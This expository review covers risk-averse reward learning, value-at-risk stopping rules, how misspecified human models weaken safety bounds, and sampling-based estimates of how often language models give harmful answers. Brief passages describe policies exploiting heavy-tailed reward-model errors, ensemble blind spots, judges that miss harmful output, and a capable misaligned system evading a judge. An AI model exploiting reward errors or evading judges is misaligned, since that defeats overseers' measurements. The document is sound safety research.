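In one of their examples, a factory can replace an ageing machine's parts at a fairly predictable cost or leave them alone at a cost that is usually low but occasionally very high. The best policy never replaces parts when λ is 1, but when λ is 0 it always replaces them in the oldest machines and sometimes does so earlier. Intermediate values of λ slightly reduced the average return but greatly improved results in the worst 1% of cases, the tail they used here.

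The other example shows that the most cautious policy depends on what the return is compared with. A single demonstration on a grid avoids red squares, but never visits one corner from which the shortest way out crosses red. If the program maximises the tail of the return, the most cautious policy takes a short cut from that corner through one red square, because white squares may also carry a penalty and the long way round crosses more of them. If it maximises the tail of the return minus the demonstrator's return, the most cautious policy avoids red altogether, because the demonstrator did. Neither version measures policy loss, which compares the policy with the best one under each reward function.

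Brown and colleagues wrote that BROIL, which uses expected shortfall, does not guarantee safety. They noted that "financial systems still occasionally crash or fail" despite risk-sensitive measures.

#### Continuous tasks

A linear program needs a finite list of states and a complete model of how the world responds. In 2021, Javed and colleagues adapted BROIL to tasks that have neither, such as controlling a robot arm. Their program runs the current policy, scores the same runs under every sampled reward function and finds the reward functions under which the policy does worst. It then adjusts the policy to do better, giving those functions extra weight. If λ is 0.8 and the tail is the worst 5%, a reward function in the tail is weighted at 0.8 + 0.2/0.05 = 4.8 times its probability, and any other at 0.8 times. Scoring runs under many reward functions takes computing time but no more runs,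 which usually use the most resources.

In one test, a simulated robot had to collect litter and stay out of a grey border area, after learning from only three comparisons between pairs of human-controlled runs. It collected an average of 8.4 pieces per episode and spent 0.1 steps in the grey area. Among five other methods, the best at collecting litter collected 3.4 pieces. A program that optimised the average of the same posterior collected 1.6, because that average gave about as much reward for being in the white area as for picking up litter. Considering several explanations of the comparisons helped the robot both do the task and avoid harm.

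A robot arm whose demonstrations never entered an uncertain region spent 1.7 steps per episode there when the program was risk-averse, compared with 13.5 when it optimised the average reward. The risk-averse arm also stayed on target slightly longer. In the Atari game Boxing, the risk-averse player won by 23.9 points on average, while no other method's average margin reached 2 points.

The comparisons somewhat favour the new method because the researchers reported the best value of λ for the litter and boxing tasks. Two of the three tests also used only three training runs. Training became unstable when λ was close to 0. In a navigation task, the policy trained with λ at 0 did worse than the one trained with λ at 0.2, even on the tail it was supposed to improve. When λ is 0, only the worst few reward functions influence training, and which functions are worst can change whenever the policy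 does.

### Deciding when there are enough demonstrations

By 2024, researchers were again using the percentile for its original purpose, to bound the loss of a policy that a robot has already learned. Trinh and colleagues tested their rule that a robot requests demonstrations until its value at risk falls below the user's threshold. They set the level at 95%, measured the loss as a share of a random policy's loss, and calculated the position in the sorted list from the exact binomial distribution instead of Brown and Niekum's approximation.

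They compared this rule with two simpler ones. Under the first, the robot stops when its policy has not changed for several demonstrations in a row. Under the second, it sets some demonstrations aside and stops when its policy matches all of those. The tests covered a grid world, a driving task, landing a spacecraft and guiding a robot around a pit of lava. A rule could fail by stopping while the true loss was still above the threshold, or by continuing when the policy was already good enough.

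In the grid and driving tasks, the value-at-risk rule made almost no errors of either kind and used at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the rule that sets some of them aside. Waiting for an unchanged policy took even fewer demonstrations but produced many more errors, because a policy can stay the same merely when the last few demonstrations are alike. In the spacecraft and lava tasks, the value-at-risk rule needed fewer demonstrations than either alternative. Across all the tests, it was significantly more accurate than waiting for an unchanged policy, but not significantly more accurate than setting demonstrations aside.

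The guarantees from 2004 and 2008 would have required too many demonstrations to be useful as stopping rules. To guarantee a loss of at most half that of a random policy in the grid worlds, Abbeel and Ng's formula requires 64,963 demonstrations and Syed and Schapire's requires 146,166. For a threshold of one tenth, they require 1.6 million and 3.7 million.

When the robot chose the states for its demonstrations, as in the 2018 work on risk-based questions, the share of states it needed to see fell by a further 13%. Trinh and colleagues also tried a rule for robots that already have a safe but mediocre policy. Such a robot stops collecting demonstrations when the 5th percentile of its improvement over the old policy exceeds a target. This rule may suit users who know what they want to improve on but not what the best possible result would be.

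Checking after every demonstration weakens the guarantee about sampling error, because the 95% confidence applies to each check separately. Over ten checks with fresh draws, there is a 40% chance that at least one reported figure lies below the true percentile, and the robot stops at the first figure that is low enough. With thousands of draws, the figure would usually be only slightly too low, and a designer could reduce the error further by drawing more reward functions before letting the robot stop.

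#### The user study

Trinh and colleagues recruited 11 people on a university campus to teach a simulated robot in the grid and driving tasks. For each task, participants either received a reward function or made up their own, then gave demonstrations one at a time until the stopping rule indicated that the robot had enough. They did this once with each of the three stopping rules, without knowing which was in use, and rated the final policy from 1 to 5. The value-at-risk rule used a threshold of 0.3.

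| Stopping rule | Share of states demonstrated: grid | Share of states demonstrated: driving | Average rating: grid | Average rating: driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value at risk below the threshold | 22% | 25% | 4.31 | 4.15 |
| Policy unchanged | 45% | 69% | 3.47 | 3.00 |
| Agreement with demonstrations set aside | 64% | 60% | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The reduction in demonstrations was statistically significant in both tasks. The increase in ratings was not, though 11 participants may be too few to detect a real difference. The ratings also measure only people's satisfaction with the robot's behaviour, and a satisfied user may not notice a loss above the threshold.

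People taught the robot with over 60% fewer demonstrations than the simulated demonstrators had needed at the same threshold. The researchers suggest that people picked informative situations, whereas those in the simulation were random. But 14% of people's demonstrations in the grid and 8% in the driving task were not the best choice under the reward function they were supposed to follow, even though some of the people had written that function themselves.

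## 2018 to 2026: what happens to the bound when the posterior is wrong

The household robot's bound of 5 has a posterior probability of 97%. Its coverage, the share of real cases in which it holds, is also 97% only if the prior, the model of human behaviour and the features of the reward function match real people.

### Posterior probability and coverage

Suppose a company installs the household robot in many homes. Half of the owners care about the rug. For them, crossing it is one unit worse than walking around it, which adds up to a policy loss of 100 over the robot's many trips. The other half have no preference between the routes. People follow the noisy-choice model with reliability c = 1.1, so owners who care cross the rug 25% of the time and the others 50%.

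In some homes, the owner crosses the rug in all five demonstrations. The odds that such an owner cares about the rug are (0.25/0.5)⁵, or about 0.03, so the posterior probability is 3%. Among 1,000 such homes, the bound of 5 fails in the 30 or so where the owner cares and holds in the rest. The coverage is therefore 97%, the same as the posterior probability that the bound holds.

In the next table the facts about owners change, but the designers' model stays the same. The designers report 97% in every row.

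| What is true of owners | Share of these homes where the owner cares | Coverage of the bound of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| What the designers assume | 3% | 97% |
| 80% of all owners care, not half | 11% | 89% |
| Owners choose less reliably (c = 0.5) | 20% | 80% |
| Half of owners mind the robot's dirty wheels but cross freely themselves | 50% | 50% |

The prior is wrong in the second row, the model of behaviour in the third, and the features in the fourth, where the reward function has no term for wheels.

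*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) tests the case where the prior, the assumed reliability of the demonstrator and the sampling from the posterior are all right. The experiment used 100 grid worlds with random rewards. The learning program started with the same prior and reliability that the researchers had used to generate the worlds and the demonstrations, although neither is known for real demonstrators. With careful sampling from the posterior, the program's 90% intervals contained the true reward in 89% of states.

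### Assuming near-perfect demonstrators

Brown and Niekum tested how the bound behaves when c, the demonstrator's assumed reliability, is wrong. In 200 grid worlds, their simulated demonstrator took the best action 80% of the time and a random one 20% of the time. They calculated the 95% value-at-risk bound with several values of c. At c = 50, the bound was tight but often lower than the true policy loss. Values above 1 and up to 10 gave highly accurate bounds that were still tighter than the worst-case bound. Earlier researchers had used values between 25 and 500 for expert demonstrations.

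A high c causes the model to treat slips as deliberate choices. If an action is worth 0.1 less than the best one, the model makes it 148 times less likely than the best action at c = 50, but only 1.6 times less likely at c = 5. The higher value therefore favors reward functions under which the slip was a good move. It also narrows the posterior, which tightens the bound, so a tight bound is not evidence that the bound is accurate.

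The household example is far more sensitive. The table shows the reported bound for an owner who crossed the rug five times, assuming the draws match the posterior probabilities. The bound is the 961st-smallest of 1,000 losses.

| Assumed c | Probability that the owner cares | Draws with a loss of 100 | Reported bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | almost 0% | 0 | 5 |
| 1.10 | 3.0% | 30 | 5 |
| 1.02 | 4.0% | 40 | 100 |
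| 0.5 | 19.7% | 197 | 100 |

Lowering c from 1.10 to 1.02 produces ten more bad draws and moves the bound from 5 to 100, yet five demonstrations are too few to tell these two values apart. A slightly different prior also moves the bound to 100. If the designers thought that 60% rather than 50% of owners cared about the rug, the posterior probability at c = 1.10 would be 4.5%.

Brown and Niekum left the choice of c to future work. Bajgar and colleagues found that it is safer to set it too low than too high. They trained their program on demonstrators of four levels of reliability, assuming each level in turn, and measured how much probability it gave to the best action. Slightly underestimating a demonstrator's reliability did less harm than overestimating it. With very few demonstrations, deliberate underestimation gave the best results.

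### When small errors become large ones

A wrong c matters less with unlimited data. Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a program using the noisy-choice model with the wrong c still finds a reward function that ranks all policies correctly. The program also identifies the best policies for any demonstrator who takes every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often. These guarantees don't hold for a program that assumes perfect demonstrators.

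The reason is that a person with c = 2 and reward function R behaves exactly like a person with c = 50 and reward function R/25. A program that assumes c = 50 will find R/25, which ranks policies in the same order. However, every loss under R/25 is 25 times too small, so the correct ranking is not enough to bound policy loss. Dividing by the loss of a random policy, as Trinh and colleagues do, removes this error. Fixing the scale of the reward, as Brown and Niekum do, excludes R/25 from the candidates, so the program must use a reward function that fits the behaviour less well.

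Other errors remain however much data the program gets. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite order. If the program is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or about how actions change the world, none of the standard models of behaviour can guarantee an error below 0.5.

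The discount result arises because adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward is harmless only when γ equals the discount factor in use. If two owners' reward functions differ by 0.90Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the added terms cancel at a discount factor of 0.90, but at 0.91 a difference of 0.01 × Φ(s′) remains for every move to state s′. If Φ is 1,000 in the kitchen, that difference is 10 points on every visit there. This example requires a very large Φ, and Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the reward functions might rule out such cases. The restriction must not also rule out the true reward function.

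They also proved that small errors in the assumed behaviour can completely reverse the inferred ranking. Suppose an owner slightly prefers one cupboard and uses it 51% of the time. If a small unmodelled habit lowers this to 49%, the program infers the opposite preference. The resulting loss is small in the owner's units, because the owner is nearly indifferent between the cupboards, but large as a share of a random policy's loss.

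#### Reasons for optimism

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They too proved a negative result. When actions are continuous, one can always invent a demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the program assumes but leads it to a badly wrong reward function. But this demonstrator has to depart from the program's assumptions at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which they consider unlikely in practice.

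Hong and colleagues' positive result limits the average squared error in the reward parameters to a constant times the KL divergence between the true and assumed behaviour. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The result requires strong log-concavity, which roughly means that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. They also give a simple navigation task that violates this condition.

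The researchers tested the idea on simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control over events, and on ten volunteers playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The program had to infer where the pad was from how the volunteers played. They often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers made the assumed behaviour more like the players' actual behaviour, the error in the inferred location fell steadily.

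The two groups of researchers disagree partly about what to measure. Skalse and Abate object that two sets of reward parameters can be close together and still rank policies in opposite order. They also point out that Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. Their theorems show that no guarantee covers every reward function, but they don't show that large errors are common. Hong and colleagues' experiments suggest that errors are often modest, though the program had to infer only a single number in those tasks.

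The type of error people make may matter more than its size. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan found that assuming noisy rationality led to very poor inferences about people with other biases. Inferences were much better when the program assumed the right type of bias, such as short-sightedness, even if it had the strength wrong. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that most methods assume a person's behaviour stays fixed, although people often improve as they demonstrate.

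Most of these results concern a single inferred reward function. A wide posterior can still include the true reward function when the most likely one is wrong, but this protection weakens as more demonstrations narrow the posterior. If the model of behaviour is wrong, the posterior may narrow to the wrong reward function. If a robot then adopts the best policy for that function, its bound will be close to zero, but its true loss will not have fallen.

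### Missing features and shared mistakes

A reward function can also omit something people care about, or include something they don't. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) represents the second case as

r = αq + (1 − α)s

where r is the learned reward, q is how acceptable an output really is, and s is a spurious feature that happened to accompany good outputs in the preference data. Take α = 0.7. An output with q = 0.9 and s = 0 scores 0.63, while one with q = 0.5 and s = 1 scores 0.65. A system that maximises the learned reward picks the worse output. The learned reward could still have predicted people's choices well in the original data, where s and q rose together.

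The damage depends on how heavy-tailed the error is. Developers of language models often use human preferences to train a reward model, a neural network that scores answers, and then train the language model to score highly. To limit the damage from errors, they penalise KL divergence from the original model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this penalty can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed. Some policies then earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model.

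Suppose, as a rough example, that a reward model's errors have a tail index κ of 2, so that one answer in a trillion scores at least a million points too high. A policy that gives such answers 0.1% of the time gains at least 1,000 points in average reward. Its KL divergence rises by only about 0.02, and 99.9% of its answers are as useful as before. If the errors followed a light-tailed exponential distribution, the same change would add only about 0.03 points. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they tested were consistent with light-tailed errors, but warn that future ones may not be.

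Some developers train several reward models and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty, using the ensemble as a rough substitute for a posterior. According to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), ensembles are more robust when a system encounters new kinds of data, but they retain blind spots that a policy can exploit. If the people who compared answers tended to prefer long ones, every member may reward length and give a long, useless answer a high score. Adding members doesn't solve this, because when the errors of any two members have a correlation of 0.5, averaging 100 of them reduces the typical error by only 29%. A percentile taken across the ensemble cannot reveal the error that all the members share.

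### Imperfect sampling

Even with the right model, a program may not draw properly from the posterior. If neighbouring draws in the random walk are too similar, 1,000 of them may carry only as much information as 100 independent ones. The margin for sampling error should then be wider, and the formula gives position 99 out of 100 instead of 961 out of 1,000. If 3% of the draws are bad, the loss is 100 at position 99 out of 100 and 5 at position 961 out of 1,000.

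Faster methods fit a simple distribution, such as a bell curve, to the posterior. Bajgar and colleagues compared two of them in their 100 grid worlds. The 90% intervals from AVRIL, an older method, contained the true reward in only 52% of states. AVRIL keeps a single estimate of how good each action is, so it leaves out much of the uncertainty about the best policy. Bajgar and colleagues' own method, QVIRL, tracks that uncertainty, and its 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90% of states.

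Good coverage at 90% doesn't guarantee a good estimate of the tail. Bajgar and colleagues also trained policies to maximise the average return in the worst 10% of cases. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best scores 100, the risk-averse policy scored 62.1 in those cases with careful sampling and 49.7 with QVIRL. A QVIRL policy that ignored risk scored 49.0, barely less than the risk-averse one.

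### Remedies

Designers who are unsure how reliable owners are can average over several models. If they give equal weight to c = 0.5, 1.1 and 5, the probability that the owner cares about the rug is 8.4%, and the bound is 100. To do this, they need a posterior for each model and weights they can defend. The average covers only the models they include, all of which may omit the wheels.

Learning the model of human behaviour from the demonstrations is hard. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review two earlier studies of the problem. Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn people's biases from data and ran into serious practical difficulties. In 2018 Armstrong and Mindermann proved that learning the biases and the reward function together, with a preference for the simplest joint explanation, always leads to degenerate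 solutions. For example, the same behaviour fits a person who likes clean plates and acts sensibly, and one who hates clean plates and always does the opposite of what they want.

Designers can avoid weighting the models by reporting the range across them, as Danielsson and colleagues did for banks. The range here is 5 to 100, which shows that the bound depends on an assumption the designers cannot check. A robot cannot use this range to decide when to stop asking for demonstrations, unless the designers always use the highest figure and accept the extra caution. As with the banks' models, a narrow range would be weak reassurance.

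A safety multiplier takes even less work, but in the household example the Basel Committee's factor of three would only raise the bound from 5 to 15, still far below the loss of 100. Multiplying the bound helps when the posterior understates the size of losses, not when it puts too little probability on a separate, much larger loss. For that second error, designers can raise the coverage level instead. If they want 95% coverage, they can report the 99% value at risk, which holds at least 95% of the time even if the true chance of exceeding it is up to five times what the posterior implies. In Brown and Niekum's grid worlds with perfect demonstrators, the 99% bound was only 15% to 22% higher than the 95% bound, but in the household example it is 20 times as high.

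#### Robust sets

Designers can also consider a whole set of posteriors and report the worst result. Expected shortfall already does this for the average loss. The 95% expected shortfall is the highest average loss under any posterior that makes no reward function more than 20 times as probable as the designers' own posterior does. The most pessimistic of these posteriors gives the 30 bad functions a combined probability of 60% instead of 3%, so the average loss is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 5 = 62. This does not protect against reward functions that the designers left out, because those have zero probability under every posterior in the set.

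Other researchers do not assign probabilities to reward functions. Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, collect all reward functions under which the demonstrator performs well, though not necessarily best, and train a policy to minimise its largest loss across them. Their policies outperformed standard imitation methods in complex tasks and new environments. The approach needs at least one function in the set to match the real task. Designers choose the size of the set, and a small set may contain no such function, but no policy can do well under every function in a very large one.

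Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, study sets of reward functions that require only a range for the demonstrator's own policy loss, such as 0 to 10, and no model of how people make mistakes. They prove that, without further assumptions, a program cannot learn such a set efficiently when there are many possible states. They propose instead to score individual reward functions by how close the demonstrator comes to the best possible performance under each one, which is feasible in some large problems.

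#### More data

More demonstrations reduce the uncertainty that the model represents. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims for a policy whose loss is probably small, the same target as Trinh and colleagues' stopping rule. It proves that until a policy meets the target, the expert's answer in at least one state should be informative. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Villin, Freihaut and colleagues let the program choose the environment for each demonstration, and it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations to learn equally useful rewards.

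Both guarantees assume that the expert follows the noisy-choice model. Villin and colleagues show that if the expert does not, for instance because the model assumes the wrong reliability, an additional error remains, proportional to how far the expert falls short of the assumed behaviour. Choosing questions well also requires a well-calibrated posterior. When Bajgar and colleagues let their programs choose where to ask, AVRIL, whose posterior is overconfident, stopped improving after 10 questions.

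Model errors can also increase the amount of data needed. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) analyses learning from comparisons of randomly chosen pairs of items. The number of comparisons needed for n items grows as n log n if people follow the standard preference model exactly, but as n² with any departure from it. For 500 items, ignoring constant factors, that is about 3,000 comparisons against 250,000.

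In the home where the owner minds only the robot's dirty wheels, more demonstrations of the same kind make the posterior more misleading. After ten crossings, the designers' posterior gives a 0.1% probability that the owner cares about the rug, down from 3% after five, although half of such owners still mind the wheels. The designers could discover the problem at once by showing the owner a recording of the robot crossing the rug and asking whether that was acceptable. But they would have to add a term for wheels to the reward function before the answer could correct the bound.

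## 2015 to 2026: bounds computed from samples of an AI system's behaviour

The designers could show an owner many recordings of the robot and ask whether each was acceptable. They could then bound how often the robot does something unacceptable, or how bad its worst runs are, without a posterior over reward functions. They would need a reliable judge of each outcome and samples that resemble what the robot will meet in use. If the worst outcomes are too rare to appear in the samples, they must also assume that the tail continues the pattern of the cases they did see.

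Most of these bounds are on the cost or return of a system's behaviour rather than its policy loss, because nobody calculates what the best policy would have achieved. They also account for randomness in the system's behaviour or its inputs, whereas Brown and Niekum's percentile accounts for uncertainty about the reward function.

### Reweighting recorded runs

*High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) bounded the average return of a new policy using only runs recorded under an old one. This is useful when trying a bad policy would be dangerous or expensive. The evaluator needs to know the reward in each recorded run and how likely the old policy was to take each action.

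Each run gets a weight, which is the probability that the new policy would have chosen the recorded actions divided by the probability that the old policy chose them:

weight = [ π_new(a₁|s₁) × … × π_new(a_T|s_T) ] / [ π_old(a₁|s₁) × … × π_old(a_T|s_T) ]

Suppose the household robot crosses the rug on 10% of evenings under its old policy and would cross it on 90% under a new one. Each recorded evening with a crossing then gets a weight of 9, and each evening without one gets a weight of about 0.11. The average of the weighted returns is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's average return.

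In long runs, the ratios multiply into weights so large that a few runs can dominate the average. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of ten recorded actions, the run has a weight of 1,024. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and no weight exceeds 1,024, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 12.5 at 95% confidence with 10,000 recorded runs, which is useless because the return cannot exceed 1.

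Thomas and his co-authors reduced the margin by capping very large weighted returns at a threshold. If returns are never negative, capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the original one. With a threshold of 10, the margin in the example falls to 0.12. The bound still concerns only the average, so a policy with a few terrible runs can pass. And if the robot never crossed the rug under the old policy, the records contain no information about what happens when it does.

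### Simulated runs of a robot

A simulator can supply runs of the new policy itself. In *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024) treat the simulator as a random number generator that produces one cost per run. Their bounds depend only on these costs, so they work for any policy and robot, however complicated.

To bound value at risk, the evaluator sorts the costs of n runs and uses one of the highest as the bound, as Trinh and colleagues did with losses under sampled reward functions. At 95% confidence, this requires at least 59 runs for the 95% value at risk and 299 for the 99% value at risk, the same numbers as for the household robot's clean record.

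Bounding expected shortfall also requires a cap on the loss from a single run. Suppose one run in a million has a loss of a trillion. This adds a million to the average loss and at least as much to the expected shortfall, but a sample of 1,000 runs would almost certainly miss it. No number of ordinary runs can rule out such a case, so without a cap an evaluator cannot bound either figure. Value at risk needs no cap because it does not depend on the size of such losses.

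With a cap B, the bound at level τ and confidence 1 − δ is

ES bound = [ εB + (k/n − ε − τ) × J₍ₖ₎ + (J₍ₖ₊₁₎ + … + J₍ₙ₎)/n ] / (1 − τ), with ε = √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

J₍ₖ₎ is the kth-smallest cost, and k is the first position at which the middle term is not negative. The formula averages the worst observed costs, but replaces a share ε of all outcomes with the cap in case the sample missed some bad ones.

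Suppose all 1,000 runs have a loss of 5 and no run can have a loss above 100. The bound on the 95% expected shortfall is then 79. It would be 775 if the cap were 1,000, and 12 with 100,000 runs and a cap of 100. The formula is looser than necessary here. If the evaluator had fixed a threshold of 5 in advance, 1,000 runs with no loss above it would show that higher losses have a probability of at most 0.3%, which limits the expected shortfall to about 11 when the cap is 100. In tests with 100 runs, Vincent and colleagues also found their expected-shortfall bound somewhat loose and their value-at-risk bound quite tight.

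#### When the simulator is wrong

These guarantees assume that the simulator matches reality exactly. Vincent and colleagues measure the mismatch by α, the most by which the simulator understates the probability of exceeding any given loss. If α is 3 percentage points, the evaluator can bound the real 95% value at risk with the simulated 98% value at risk. If α is 5 points or more, no simulated percentile is high enough. For expected shortfall, the evaluator adds α to ε, which gives the cap more weight. In the example with 100,000 runs, an α of 3 points raises the bound from 12 to 69.

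Ignoring the mismatch between simulation and reality can make a bound much less reliable than its stated confidence. The largest of 299 simulated costs bounds the 99% value at risk with 95% confidence, but if the simulator understates the probability of high costs by half a percentage point, the guaranteed confidence is only 78%. Vincent and colleagues tested their general formula for this loss of confidence on a simulated running robot whose starting position varied more than they had assumed when computing the bounds. The bounds held less often as a result, but never less often than the formula predicted. They acknowledge that the size of the mismatch, α, is hard to specify, though past experience or a comparison with real runs can help.

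Choosing between policies also weakens the guarantee. Suppose an evaluator calculates 95% confidence bounds for 100 identical policies, using new runs for each, and picks the policy with the lowest bound. The bounds differ only by chance, and the probability that the lowest one holds can be as low as 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. To restore 95% confidence, each bound needs about 99.95% confidence, which raises the minimum number of runs per policy from 299 to 754 for a 99% value at risk.

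### Counting a language model's harmful answers

Language models usually choose each word, or piece of a word, at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer many times and then a harmful one. An evaluator can sample n answers and have a person or another model judge each one. If none is harmful, the calculation for homes without an exception applies again, and the probability q of a harmful answer satisfies, with 95% confidence,

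q ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

After 10,000 harmless answers, the bound on the rate of harmful answers is 0.03%. If users send that prompt a million times a day, a rate that high would still produce about 300 harmful answers a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million harmless answers.

Without assuming anything about how the model works, the calculation assumes that the samples are independent, that they come from the same distribution as the answers the system gives in use, and that the judge recognises harm. If the judge misses half of the harmful answers, the true bound is twice as high.

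### Correcting for a poor judge

People are the natural judges of toxic language but cost too much to rate every answer, so developers use scoring models. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, use a limited number of human ratings to set a cut-off for the machine's scores. The method works as follows:

1. The language model generates a set of answers to each of n prompts, and both people and the scoring model rate every answer.
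2. For each possible cut-off, a program discards the answers whose machine score is too high and records the worst human rating among the rest.
3. It calculates the value at risk or expected shortfall of these worst ratings across the prompts, and adds a margin for sampling error.
4. It chooses the highest cut-off that keeps the result below the target, provided that all lower cut-offs do so too.

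In use, the language model generates answers until one has a machine score below the cut-off. It can also decline to answer, which counts as no harm, so a system that always declined would meet any target.

For expected shortfall at level β, the margin at 95% confidence is 1.645 × s / ((1 − β)√n), where s is the standard deviation of the ratings after all those below the β percentile are set to that percentile. If s is 0.1 and β is 90%, the margin is 0.21 with 60 prompts and 0.02 with 6,000. Expected shortfall needs a cap, and ratings usually have one because they run between fixed limits. But with a cap, an offensive answer may get the same score as one that leads to a disaster.

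The scoring model does not have to agree with people, because the method measures what people think of the answers that the system lets through. Chen and colleagues tested this with 10,000 prompts and three scoring models, whose rankings of the answers had correlations of 0.57, 0.68 and 0.78 with the "human" ranking. The method kept the risk at or close to its target even with the worst scoring model, but with worse scoring models the language model had to generate more answers before one passed.

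In this test, an existing toxicity model stood in for the human raters, and the researchers made the scoring models by retraining that model on biased data. Real raters may disagree with a machine in less regular ways. The main guarantee also holds only in the limit of many prompts. The researchers compared two alternatives with exact guarantees for any number of prompts, but both were more cautious and required more answers. Any of the guarantees may fail if users' prompts differ from those that people rated.

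### Forecasting behaviour at deployment scale

A developer may test a few thousand prompts before releasing a model that will receive billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use a small sample of prompts to predict how risky the worst prompt in a much larger sample would be. They first estimated, for each test prompt, the probability p that an answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This gives more information than a single harmless answer, because it distinguishes a prompt that produces the behaviour once in 1,000 answers from a much safer one that produces it once in a billion.

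They then apply extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the tail eventually takes a simple form. Here it implies that the highest probability to expect among n prompts, p(n), follows

−ln p(n) = C × n^(−s)

with two constants, C and s, that a program estimates from the ten riskiest test prompts. Suppose 1,000 test prompts suggest that p(100) is one in a million and p(1,000) is one in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in prompts then reduces −ln p by a third. The forecast is 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 prompts, 1.7% for the worst of 100,000 and 6.5% for the worst of a million.

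Small risks add up over many prompts. If 100,000 prompts each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

The researchers tested the forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using up to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. On average, they were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude.

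An alternative method fitted a bell-shaped curve to all the test prompts instead of only the riskiest. Its forecasts were off by 2.4 orders of magnitude on average, and it underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme value method. Banks had a similar problem with the normal distribution, which fitted ordinary days well but understated the largest losses.

For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues replaced the judge with a calculation of the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence. This takes much less computation than sampling thousands of answers, but it misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test, they sampled answers and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would produce harmful answers more than half the time.

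The forecasts extended over at most three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast for a billion prompts would require testing a billion prompts. The researchers drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source. They did not study what happens if users change their behaviour, and they point out that people who want harmful answers may adapt to the model.

### Estimating rare probabilities by reweighted sampling

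Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability of a harmful answer without the shortcut of a fixed sentence. They sample from a distribution q in which harmful answers are more common than under the model's own distribution p, and correct for the difference:

estimate = average of [ p(answer) / q(answer) ] × h(answer)

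where h is 1 if the judge considers the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. The ratio is the same kind of weight that Thomas and his co-authors gave to recorded runs. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times. A sample of 500 ordinary answers has a 95% chance of containing none. If harmful answers are instead 1,000 times as common under q, about 50 of the 500 will be harmful, and each counts for one thousandth. The estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000.

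*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared such reweighting with methods that extrapolate from the model's internal calculations, using small language models. Wu and Hilton used 65,536 model calls to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and checked the results with more than four billion calls. Both approaches were more accurate than plain sampling, and reweighting was the most accurate. But reweighting gives an estimate of zero if it finds no examples of the rare output, so Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation.

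Angell and colleagues first showed that judging a single answer to a request can miss much of a model's possible behaviour. They put 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models, without any tricks to get round the safety training. For each request, they judged the answer the model gives when it always chooses the most likely next word, and then 10,000 random answers.

| Model | Requests where the single answer was harmful | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
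|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A request with a one in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer on each try has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries, so the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B doesn't mean that 74% of its answers were harmful.

A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests a lower false-alarm rate, at most about two answers in 100,000 if false alarms were equally likely for every request. That rate could explain only 18 percentage points of the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B, unless the judge makes more mistakes with that model's answers. Angell and colleagues list the fallible judge as a limitation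 and warn that a capable misaligned system could produce harm that a judge would miss.

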